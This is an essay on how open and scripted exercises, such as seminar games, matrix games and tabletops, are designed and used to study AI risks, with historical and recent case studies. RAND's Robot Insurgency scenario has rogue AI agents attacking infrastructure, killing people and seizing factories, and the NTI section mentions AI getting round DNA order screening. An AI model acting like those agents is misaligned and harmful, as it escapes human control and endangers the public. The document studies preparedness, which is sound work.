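# Seminar games, matrix games and free play in exercises on AI risks that cross several fields

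## What distinguishes an open exercise from a scripted one?

In seminar games, matrix games and free play, the participants help determine what happens in the exercise. In a seminar game, people who know the subject talk through a developing situation, make decisions and consider the consequences. In a matrix game, players propose actions and argue about whether they would succeed. In free play, players choose their actions with few limits, and the organisers respond. Defence organisations have used all three for years, and groups that study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now run similar exercises.

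In a scripted exercise, the organisers write the main events beforehand, and those events occur whatever the participants decide. This is a good way to rehearse the response to a danger that somebody has already described. But many worries about AI concern dangers that nobody has described very well. The main attraction of more open formats is the hope that they might help to find some of these dangers, though it is harder to say whether they do.

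### Wargames and tabletop exercises

The open formats are kinds of wargame, which need not involve a war. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model in which events affect the players' decisions and the players' decisions affect events. The second half is the important one. NATO's transformation command likewise requires, in its own handbook, that people make decisions and then respond to the consequences. By that test, a computer simulation that runs thousands of battles with no human player is useful analysis but not a wargame.

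The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written for British emergency planners, describes a tabletop exercise as a structured discussion away from live operations. A facilitator presents the scenario in phases, adds information along the way and asks the participants questions. The guidance calls these phases "turns", as in a game, but the facilitator can read out the second phase as written, whatever the participants said about the first.

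An invented emergency illustrates the parts that open and scripted exercises share. An infectious disease is spreading through a large city. In the same week, a criminal group uses AI tools to help disrupt the computer systems that hospitals use to order supplies. Then many synthetic messages, some imitating the voices of health officials, tell people to stay away from hospitals.

The scenario is that background, up to the first decision. The players take the roles of actors: the health ministry, a hospital network, a medical supplier, the national cybersecurity agency and perhaps the criminal group. Control is the team that runs the game, feeds information to the players and announces what happens. An inject is a prepared item that control gives the players at a set point, such as a report that one hospital has two days of intravenous fluid left. Suppose the ministry orders every hospital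 to disconnect from the supplier's systems. Deciding whether this contains the disruption or merely leaves more wards without fluid is called adjudication. Afterwards, players and control discuss what happened and why in an after-action review. The Cabinet Office recommends a short "hot debrief" before anybody leaves.

Organisers usually keep their injects in a master scenario events list, which guidance from NACCHO, the US association of local health officials, describes as a "chronological timeline of expected actions and scripted events". In FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, training material from the US emergency management agency, controllers use the list to keep participants' activity within predefined boundaries. The expected actions also provide a baseline for identifying unscripted routes. A route is a sequence of events that leads from an AI capability or failure to a harm, and it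 is unscripted if players produce it and it was neither in the written scenario nor among the expected actions.

An exercise can use a list of planned events and still be open. NATO accepts scripted injects as a way to put players under pressure in a wargame, along with a live opponent and scarce resources. The UK Ministry of Defence also accepts events lists, but warns designers against using them to write the whole story in advance. A fair test of openness is whether different decisions by the players would have changed the next event.

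### Two questions inside the word "open"

People who call an exercise open may mean that the players can attempt anything they think of, or that nobody has fixed the results beforehand. An exercise can have one of these properties without the other. The health ministry's players might be free to propose anything while control reads out the next scripted event regardless. Or they might have to pick from three options on a card, after which a panel of experts carefully works out what that choice would do.

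Open and scripted exercises are easily confused because most of the terms used to describe them concern how results are decided. NATO observes that attempts to classify wargames mostly classify methods of adjudication. The oldest distinction of this kind, between rigid and free adjudication, comes from nineteenth-century Prussia.

In the 1820s two Prussian officers, von Reisswitz and his son, developed a game of tactical manoeuvre called Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). In 1824 they showed it to the chief of the Prussian General Staff, who introduced it to the army. In its classic form, each side sat at its own table and saw only what its troops would plausibly know, while a team of umpires at a third table kept the full picture. Rules and results tables determined the outcome of each encounter. Under this method, called rigid adjudication, any umpire would reach the same result from the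 same orders and, where the rules call for dice, the same roll.

According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, the rules grew to cover the small details of movement and combat, and many players began to exploit them to win instead of studying military problems. In 1876 Colonel Julius von Verdy du Vernois published a short book proposing a remedy. As the Hoover Institution summarises it, he wanted umpires to decide outcomes from their own expertise instead of using the charts and tables. This method, known as free adjudication, made games faster, and officers played them more often.

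Free adjudication also depends on the umpire's knowledge and nerve, a weakness that took some years to show in free Kriegsspiel. opanalytics.ca's *Background and History of Seminar War Games* traces the game's early success to umpires who had fought in the campaigns of the 1860s and 1870s, and whose rulings players rarely challenged. As those men retired, their successors lacked the same credibility, and an umpire whose player outranked him might feel obliged to give way.

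Most designers now work between the extremes. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises a semi-rigid method, in which rules produce a result that the adjudicator may change or overrule, and a consensual one, in which players and adjudicators form a collective opinion.

Two small British games show that the method of resolving moves need not determine how much the players can decide. Philip Sabin of King's College London designed a game about the opening campaign of the First World War for a 2014 conference at Windsor Castle. From 2015, officer cadets at the Sandhurst military academy played out a platoon attack against one another. In both games, players chose their own plans without knowing their opponents'. Sabin resolved every order with four pages of rules and no dice, while the Sandhurst instructors compared each move with the opponents' map and judged the result from experience.

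The four formats look like this when the two questions are kept apart:

| Format | Who decides what players may attempt? | Who decides what then happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted exercise | Designers, through the tasks and questions they set | Designers, in advance |
| Seminar game | Players, within the situation that the facilitator presents | Facilitator, experts or the whole group, mostly by judgement |
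| Matrix game | Players, provided they can argue that the action would work | Players and umpire, by weighing the arguments, often with two dice for the remaining doubt |
| Free play | Players, with few limits | Control, usually by judgement, sometimes with rules or models |

The table simplifies practice, partly because its columns affect each other. A rule book can only resolve actions that its writer foresaw, so rigid adjudication tends to narrow what players attempt, even when nothing is forbidden. A general in Sabin's game who wanted to negotiate a separate peace would presumably have found no rule for it. In free play, players may try almost anything, but control still decides the outcome, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player". If control can't see how the ministry's disconnection order would affect the outbreak, the game will leave that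 effect out.

### Labels that change between communities

Wargamers also use "open" in a third sense, unrelated to either column. They call a game open when all the players can see the same information, and closed when each side sees only part of it. A closed game can still give its players complete freedom of action.

Other terms also vary between organisations. British civil planners mostly avoid "wargame"; the Cabinet Office prefers "stress test", and its summary of the term is nearly word for word the military definition without the warfare. Some organisations call control the "white cell", but in the UK Ministry of Defence's scheme white stands for diplomats, international bodies and humanitarian organisations, who are characters in the game. The California Hospital Association's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*, which follows the US federal classification,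 describes a seminar as an informal talk that introduces people to a new plan, with no game in it. Even the defence handbooks differ over the seminar game. The UK Ministry of Defence requires players to face the consequences of their decisions, under adjudication that tends towards free, while NATO describes a structured discussion of actions and likely consequences with no formal adjudication.

"Matrix game" is the term most likely to mislead a reader who comes from economics. In game theory it means a table of payoffs, with one player's strategies along the rows and the other's along the columns. A wargamer's matrix game has no payoff table. Players make up their actions as they go, and the outcome depends on the quality of the reasons they give.

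*The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, places the Hub's work on a spectrum that runs from facilitated discussion through the tabletop exercise and the "enhanced" tabletop exercise to the full adversarial wargame. The Hub, which opened in March 2024, attaches quality checks to its games but does not define the four steps in the framework. Live opposition seems to increase along the spectrum, and with it the extent to which one team's decision changes another team's problem. The Cabinet Office makes a similar distinction between tabletop exercises and stress tests, describing stress tests as dynamic and adversarial.

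The scale does not quite measure openness, because a facilitated discussion may go in any direction without any decision having an effect, and a fully adversarial wargame may restrict players to a short list of moves. Seminar and matrix games probably belong somewhere in the middle, though the Hub does not place them.

### Why AI risk strains exercise design

Selway, who manages training at the UK's defence wargaming school, argues in *Different Wargames for Different Purposes* that a rigid game needs more data because it constrains the players, and that its designer has to be confident of understanding the subject. A free-play game needs less data, he argues, because more of its content comes from the players, but it depends on having the right players and experts in the room. Both conditions are hard to meet in exercises on AI risk.

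A route may be hard to script because it crosses several domains, meaning fields of specialist knowledge such as epidemiology or computer security. The ministry's order to disconnect looks prudent to a security specialist, but someone who runs hospital logistics knows that staff will now place orders by telephone, slowly. An epidemiologist might ask whether case reports travel over the same connections, in which case the city's information about the outbreak will soon be out of date. A specialist in public communication would see that officials without current figures have little to set against the false messages. Patients then stay at home, the disease spreads further, and a few weeks later the hospitals need more supplies than ever. Although each step is ordinary to one person at the table, hardly anybody could have written down the whole chain.

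A designer can consult all four specialists beforehand and put the chain into a script. But consulting them one at a time is less likely to reveal a link that a specialist notices only after someone else's decision has changed the problem. Clever generalists are no obvious substitute for the specialists, as NATO sees little scientific evidence that uninformed players contribute valuable insights.

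Adjudication also suffers. NATO cautions that tables from industrial-age warfare would destroy confidence in a game about future digital combat. Designers of AI exercises face the same problem much sooner, because a table of how quickly attackers work with AI tools, or how many people a synthetic message persuades, could be out of date within a year. This pushes them towards free adjudication. Verdy du Vernois's umpires could draw on their experience of war, but an umpire today who has managed an epidemic or a cyberattack on a hospital may still have to guess what happens when the two coincide and nobody trusts the announcements.

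## What does a scripted AI exercise settle in advance?

Planners of a scripted exercise decide what they want to test before they invent the emergency. FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), has them agree on objectives, list the tasks that would show whether a group has met them, and then choose a scenario that makes those tasks necessary. An objective should be narrow enough to measure. In the doctrine's example, the staff of an imaginary Central City must receive, write and send out a public alert about a hazardous material spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it.

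Most of the script follows from an objective like that. Somebody has to report the spill to the right office at a known time, and an evaluator has to be there to time the response. The events list also includes contingency injects, which controllers keep in reserve in case the staff don't take an expected action. Each entry on the list gives the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves. A blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* on the Massachusetts state website has a box for the expected outcome, with a space beside it for notes.

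Planners use the full list mainly for exercises in which people do their jobs in real time. For a tabletop exercise, they usually write a situation manual, which tells participants the story, and a facilitator guide, which lists the issues to raise at each stage. Secure Community Network's *Exercise Scenario* (2024), a handout template from an organisation that advises Jewish institutions in North America on security, has blanks for three dated episodes. It encourages participants to disagree with one another, but asks them to assume the scenario is plausible and accept its events as they come.

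Specialists do most of their work before a scripted exercise begins. They help to write the scenario, check it and advise on how quickly each event would happen. Working in advance gives them time to look things up, which they can't easily do in the middle of a game. But the planners should make no major changes after the final planning meeting, so a doctor who finds a mistake on the morning of the exercise may be too late to get it corrected.

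### The hospital emergency as a script

Suppose the planners of the invented hospital emergency want to know whether the health ministry can follow its existing plan for losing the supply system. Under the plan, the ministry disconnects the hospitals from the supplier, switches them to ordering by telephone and corrects any false information in public. A script for an hour or so around a table might look like this:

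| Time | Inject | Question from the facilitator | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Two hospitals tell the ministry that they can't place orders | Who can order a disconnection? | The ministry consults the cybersecurity agency and disconnects every hospital |
| 10:20 | One hospital has two days of intravenous fluid left | How will hospitals get supplies now? | The ministry starts telephone ordering |
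| 10:40 | A fake recording of a health official tells patients to stay at home | Who corrects this, and how? | The ministry and the hospitals issue a joint correction |
| 11:00 | The supplier restores its systems and deliveries resume | What should change in the plan? | The group lists improvements |

At 10:45 the person playing the supplier says that, with the ordering system down, the company would share out its remaining fluid according to hospital admissions. Somebody from the hospital network points out that the fake recording has just emptied some of the waiting rooms, so the hospitals whose patients believed it will appear to need very little. When those patients arrive a few days later, much sicker, the fluid will already have gone to hospitals on the other side of the city.

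It took two people from different fields to find this unscripted route. The evaluator writes it down and the facilitator praises it, but the supplier still restores its systems at 11:00, as scripted. The idea may well reach the after-action review and improve the ministry's plan, but nobody has to cope with it during the exercise. The ministry doesn't have to choose a better measure of need than admissions, and the criminals get no chance to exploit its reliance on admissions. Calling the exercise a game wouldn't necessarily help, since FEMA's doctrine lets a game's designers either write the consequences beforehand or decide them during play.

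Controllers who wanted to pursue the idea would have to write new injects on the spot. They do sometimes improvise, but often to bring players back to the plan. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, recalls making up contingency injects during exercises "to help steer them down the right path", and recruiting chief executives to telephone the players under his direction. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, controllers steered on a much larger scale by putting warships that the opposing side had sunk back into play.

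Steering players along the "right path" makes sense if the aim is to test a known plan. If the group spends half an hour on the allocation of fluid, the ministry may never get round to correcting the recording, and nobody will learn whether it can. Scripting also lets a second city repeat the exercise. If both groups hear the same recording at 10:40 and one takes three times as long to correct it, the difference probably lies in the groups or their plans. In an open game, the second group might have prevented the recording altogether, which would be interesting but hard to compare with the first group's result. However, the scripted comparison only covers problems the planners had already thought of.

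### A playbook for AI incidents

The US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents was meant to help develop a plan of this kind. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it plans with industry, led the exercise to gather material for a playbook on how companies and agencies should work together when somebody attacks an AI system.

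The participants worked through the procedures for sharing information and responding jointly to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the incident as having several stages. The objectives include examining how companies respond to it and finding weaknesses in the response plans of industry and government. Neither account indicates that a participant's answer could have changed the course of the incident.

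OpenAI, Scale AI, NVIDIA and several cloud and security companies took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. According to CyberScoop (2024), the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed. The group's expertise was mainly in AI and computer security, followed closely by law enforcement and intelligence. But no hospital, bank or power company appears on CISA's list of participants. Such a group is better placed to trace an attack through a network than to judge how an outage would affect a hospital ward.

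CISA later ran a second exercise to test a draft of the playbook with operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their own systems. Both exercises were meant to produce lessons for the playbook. The agency didn't set out to find new routes to harm and reports none. Participants could change the response plan but not the incident the designers had written, which seems sensible for a draft plan that many organisations have to share.

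### The pandemic at the Munich Security Conference

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, wrote a script for a much larger disaster. It scheduled the exercise for 13 February 2025, as a side event of the Munich Security Conference (NTI, 2025). *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants, with experience in AI, biotechnology, international security and public health. They included the chief executive of a company that makes synthetic DNA, the colonel in charge of the German armed forces' institute of microbiology, and a former president of NTI. The report does not give the length of the session.

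In the story, an extremist group called KILL-9 poses as a biotechnology start-up and engineers a dangerous virus with the help of biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data. The exercise had three stages, or moves:

| Move | Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Main subject of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus, the design tools and the lack of safeguards on them |
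| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The particular risks and benefits of the tools |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Ways to prevent misuse |

The figures come from an epidemic model that two specialists at the consultancy Deloitte developed for the exercise, using data from outbreaks of a related virus and from the COVID-19 pandemic. At the start, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. On day 30, measures such as masks and social distancing cut this by 40 per cent, to 1.44. Because that is still above one, the outbreak continues to grow. A vaccine arrives on day 400, but the world can give only 4 million doses a day, so reaching everybody would take more than five years.

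With time to prepare, the specialists produced a more careful estimate than any panel of experts could have made between two moves. But the modellers also chose the 40 per cent and both dates. If governments in the story had cut transmission by two-thirds, the average would have fallen to 0.8 and the outbreak would have shrunk. The participants in Munich had no way to bring this about, so the death toll in the story stayed at 60 million whatever they said.

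NTI had invited the participants to advise on the design tools, not to fight the epidemic, and they had more influence in this part of the exercise. In Move 3 they became members of an international commission of inquiry and considered six courses of action proposed by the exercise's designers. They judged how effective and feasible each would be and how much it would hamper science, then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further. The most popular was managed access, under which people must show who they are and why they need a powerful tool before they can use it. Controls on training data were the least popular, mainly because so much of the data is already public. Legal penalties and sanctions divided the group sharply, and several people feared that codes of conduct would be "security theater".

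Nobody in the group wanted to wait and see, and participants broadly supported an international forum on these risks. Severance and colleagues then wrote four recommendations of their own, which they say do not necessarily reflect the participants' views.

Participants also discussed dangers outside the story. They imagined a user who tells a language model what they want and leaves it to direct the design tools and robotic laboratories with hardly any human involvement. They also worried that attackers could use AI to get past the checks that companies run on DNA orders. KILL-9 does neither in the published scenario, so both routes appear to be unscripted, although Severance and colleagues don't separate the ideas that surprised them from those they had expected. People can evidently think of new dangers during a scripted exercise, but they can't play out the consequences because the next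 move is already written.

The report's first finding is that the scenario was plausible. Given who took part, their agreement carries some weight, and they didn't give it carelessly. Some pointed out that attackers would still need physical materials and practical skills that AI can't easily supply. But agreeing that a scenario is plausible is much easier than thinking of it, and people who have just spent a session working through a story may find it more convincing than they would have otherwise.

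The script also meant that no participant had to plan the attack, which matters more in biology than in most fields. Participants learned what kinds of tool KILL-9 had used and could go straight to discussing how to restrict them. In a freer exercise, somebody might have had to play KILL-9 and work out the attack in front of people well qualified to correct the mistakes. Under FEMA's doctrine, planners protect sensitive material by marking documents, limiting who receives them and keeping journalists away from the discussion. These measures help little if the players themselves are producing the dangerous information.

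### The Army's half-scripted exercise

On 27 April 2026 the US Army held AI TTX 2.0, an exercise that set the crisis in advance but left the answers open. Fourteen senior cybersecurity executives, from companies including Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, spent half a day at the Pentagon with military leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, helped design and moderate the exercise.

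The scenario was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An enemy was using AI to attack the Army's networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers asked the executives how to build AI agents that would defend the networks, and how to protect a mixture of old and new systems that fit together badly. They asked for tools that already existed. Like CISA's exercises, this one dealt mostly with computer security, although it also covered military policy and procurement.

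Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports a "more freeform seminar format", in which each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then took questions from officers and officials. The exercise had no scripted second or third move. The think tank RAND similarly combines a prepared crisis with open discussion in its Day After AGI series, on artificial general intelligence.

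Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points to consider, none of which was a product. He told reporters that the most important was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act on their own, and that it might accept more in war than in peacetime. The Army also planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

These are useful results for half a day's talk, and the question about risk goes well beyond the choice of software. But the exercise gave participants no way to test an answer. The enemy in the story adapted to every defence, whereas at the Pentagon officers questioned each proposal and nobody made the enemy's next move. An executive could therefore recommend giving the agents more freedom without seeing an attacker exploit it.

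## How does a seminar game work, and how open is it?

In a seminar game, someone would in principle have worked out the consequences of the Pentagon executives' advice, and the group would have had to deal with them. RAND has run a great many short games about AI crises and mostly leaves this step out, for fairly good reasons.

### One turn, step by step

A turn usually begins with a briefing, in which a specialist or a member of control describes the situation and answers questions of fact. The facilitator then leads a discussion until the players reach a decision, or at least until it is clear who would decide what. Next, the facilitator, a panel of experts or the players themselves assess what the decision would cause. The facilitator moves the scenario forward by a few hours or months, and the next briefing describes the new situation. Throughout, a notetaker records the decisions, the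 reasons for them and any remaining disagreement. At the end, the organisers may check their understanding by reading the main points back to the players.

In the invented hospital emergency, control opens the first turn with a briefing on the failed ordering system, the outbreak and the fake recording. The players soon reach the same problem as in the scripted version, which is that the hospitals emptied by the recording will get too little fluid if the supplier shares it out according to admissions.

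This time the ministry has to respond. It proposes to use last week's admissions, from before the recording, but an epidemiologist points out that the outbreak has since moved to the east of the city. After some argument, the ministry keeps last week's figures and sets aside a small reserve for the eastern hospitals. The notes show that the epidemiologist disagreed. The facilitator asks the hospital network how long the reserve would last, and the network says about three days. So the second turn opens on day four, with the eastern hospitals out of fluid and a crowd of patients who no longer believe the recording.

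The figure of three days is a guess, and a different hospital manager might have said six. But the guess came from someone who knows hospitals, and it gave the ministry a new problem caused by its own actions.

Four specialists could have had much of this conversation without a game. *Characteristics of a Seminar War Game* distinguishes a seminar game from an ordinary seminar by the features that come from wargaming, so a seminar with no scenario, map or clock is just a seminar, however lively. (Games about subjects other than combat can often do without the map.) The clock probably matters most. In an ordinary meeting, an expert who is asked how to share out scarce fluid can correctly reply that it depends on figures nobody has yet, but in the game the ministry has to choose before the figures arrive.

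People may not take a seminar game seriously even if it has a clock and a scenario. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Other Sources on the Web* describes a 2008 briefing by Lieutenant Colonel Peter Garretson of US Air Force headquarters, who was unimpressed by the US armed services' largest seminar games and called them BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

### NATO's imaginary weapons

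A NATO study shows how a seminar game can draw on many technical fields at once. In 1995 the alliance's military headquarters asked for a study of land warfare in 2020, especially the technologies that would matter most by then. Colonel Albert Garcia, the American officer who directed the study, explained its method in a briefing that NATO (1999) published.

The group started with 142 technologies, far too many for a game. In January 1998, three teams of officers, scientists and engineers spent a week in Paris judging whether each one would work, how much it would help and what it would cost. They kept 63, and further analysis reduced the list to 34. The technical specialists then used this work to propose 12 weapon systems, none of which existed, for a two-week "technology seminar wargame" at Fort Halstead in England that March.

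Two Blue teams, on NATO's side, fought a Red team in three scenarios, which ranged from battles between major forces to small operations short of war. The teams fought by structured debate, then filled in questionnaires about which weapons had been most effective. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Military Applications of Seminar War Gaming from the Recent Past*, the format drew on the experience of British analysts who had run similar games for their army.

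The study covered fields as far apart as explosives, electrical engineering and biotechnology, which Garcia expected to help with clearing mines and keeping soldiers healthy. A game gives specialists from such different fields something in common to argue about. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Technology Seminar War Games* describes officers who ask for a sensor with a longer range and realise, when questioned, that it should also be harder to detect and need less technical support. Officers may also find a use for an invention that its inventor had not considered, or reject the invention because nobody could maintain it during a battle.

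The School presents these plausible benefits as what the format can offer in general. Their effect on the NATO study is harder to identify, because Garcia credits the study's four priority technologies jointly to the Paris exercise, the wargame and a later conference of 60 people. The wargame may have revealed a great deal or only confirmed what the specialists already thought.

The organisers fixed the scenarios, the forces and the 12 weapons beforehand, but let the players decide how to fight. A Blue team could look for a new way to use a weapon, and Red could look for a way to defeat it, because each side had an opponent trying to win.

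### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises have no opposing team. They concern artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. RAND's researchers expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They therefore want officials to practise on a few imaginary crises first.

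*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail for one scenario. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In this scenario they played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but needn't imitate anyone who has held it.

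The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. It has two turns. A subject expert opens each turn with a briefing and takes questions. The group then discusses its aims and the courses of action that its imaginary staff has prepared, and advises the president on what to do. After the second turn, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first answers. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to consider how the government could have prevented it.

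Notetakers write down the questions that were central to the discussion, along with the capabilities and plans that players wanted. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. The notetakers also record needs that players only implied, so a capability in the final report may partly reflect the analysts' interpretation.

The format has proved easy to repeat. Around the time of the first report, in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours per run, that makes 13 or 14 players in each. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The format has also reached Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands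 and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

### Robot Insurgency

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

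RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
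| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The groups were very different. Everybody in the fourth came from government, while junior analysts made up three-quarters of the third. These categories cover only seniority and type of employer, so a junior analyst might be an expert on computer security, Chinese politics or neither. Smith and colleagues say that they chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI, AI policy and its implications for national security. They deliberately mixed officials who were technical experts on AI with others who were only interested in it. The current officials came from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

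That mix of participants makes sense for a meeting about foreign policy but seems less suited to an attack on water and power. The players wanted to take the most vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attackers reached it, but they didn't have a strong understanding of what needed defending, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. If the group didn't already include an engineer from a power company, adding one might have helped.

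The main finding was that the groups' responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They preferred a broad international coalition against terrorists, ideally with China in it. Against a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players in every run called for better ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly.

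Every group was bound to discuss attribution, because the designers had hidden the culprit and listed the uncertainty among the decisions for the first turn. It is more informative that the responses were incompatible, since this means that waiting for better evidence and acting at once both have drawbacks for a government. The groups also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and found several, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

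Players asked for many other things, including the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, backups for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons.

### The second turn was already written

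RAND placed few limits on what the players could say, but nothing they said could change the events of the exercise. If a group had isolated every suspect data centre in the first turn, it would still have learned a week later that the agents were everywhere. Another group might have blamed China and recommended sending the fleet towards Taiwan. In reality, China's forces would presumably have been on alert by the second turn and its leaders unwilling to help. The group could still change its mind and ask China to cooperate, because the exercise included no Chinese response to the fleet.

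Several of the players' ideas would have made good events. In two runs, the players considered what members of the public might do once they knew about the agents. Some thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes would also smash equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Public fear could therefore have prolonged the disaster, but no mob appeared in the exercise. The electromagnetic weapons never went off either, so the players didn't have to work out which hospitals had lost their electronics.

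The players expected their emergency measures to do serious secondary damage to the economy and society, and asked how much. In a game with adjudication, someone would have given them at least a rough answer. Here, RAND recorded the question as a subject for further analysis.

This is still a seminar game by NATO's definition, though not by the UK Ministry of Defence's stricter one. RAND calls the sessions both games and exercises.

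Writing the second turn in advance helped Smith and colleagues study the loss of control over AI. If decisions in the first turn changed what happened in the second, a capable or lucky group might contain the attack, and RAND would learn nothing about rogue agents from that group's second turn. A fixed second turn gives every group the same problem. It also lets the expert prepare a proper briefing, which would be difficult if the situation depended on a decision the group had made five minutes earlier.

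This arrangement does less harm in another scenario from the series. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs in which China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already achieved AGI and asks the government for support. This is also prewritten, but unlike the second turn in Robot Insurgency, it doesn't undo what the players had been working on. They had not spent the first turn trying to prevent it, and probably couldn't have changed it much.

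The crisis in Two Moonshots consists largely of claims that might not be true, and it brought out disagreements well suited to discussion. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players' estimates of how much time the government had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. These differences emerged without any need for adjudication, and it would be useful to know about them before a real meeting where people mean different things by the term.

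### An escaped virus

In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI accidentally escapes and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts, and published the results in April 2026.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found that the recommendations depended on a few judgements. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" that worsens existing biological threats or a "game changer". Another was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Players also had to judge at what point a threat would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

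The first two judgements are probably connected. If AI mainly helps groups that could already build a biological weapon, it makes sense to watch those groups. If it lets almost anybody build one, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks more attractive. A seminar game can reveal this connection, but even repeating it with more groups of officials can't establish which view of AI is correct. That takes experiments on what people can do with the models.

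RAND's players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop, perhaps because a health service needs to spot an outbreak early whoever made the virus and however much AI helped. The participants in Munich preferred managed access to biological design tools, but the two groups may not have disagreed. The Munich participants were choosing only among ways to prevent misuse, while RAND's players were advising on a whole crisis in which a virus was already spreading.

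### Many short games or one long one

RAND kept the exercise to two hours so that it could run many sessions with different kinds of people. Smith and colleagues argue that when nobody knows what an AI crisis would look like, participants with a wider range of experience should raise more of the issues. Senior people, such as a former deputy secretary, may also be able to spare the time for a session this short. NATO's wargame took two working weeks, as long as about forty RAND sessions.

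The four runs of Robot Insurgency offer some support for this argument. In the second turn, every group recommended measures that required large-scale coordination between the government and companies, foreign partners and civil society. Only one group is on record as pointing out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this. The point is not obscure, but the other three groups apparently missed it, and RAND would most likely have missed it too if it had run the scenario only once. How much weight to give an idea that only one group raises is a separate problem.

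Seminar games leave little time to explore an idea in depth. Two hours split among a dozen people gives each of them ten minutes, less the time for briefings, and less again if a senior official or a confident expert does most of the talking. A player can point out in that time that the networks may be down, but can't work out how a president would then reach the power companies, what the companies would do in the meantime and which of their decisions would make things worse. A route that crosses several fields tends to need this kind of patient follow-up, as with the intravenous fluid, where one specialist's remark became dangerous only after two others had added to it.

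Designers might restore some of the depth with fairly little extra work by writing three versions of the second turn, say one for groups that blamed China, one for those that shut down most of the country's networks and one for those that waited. Control would then pick the version that fits. The players' decisions would matter, but only in ways the designers had foreseen, and the runs would be harder to compare.

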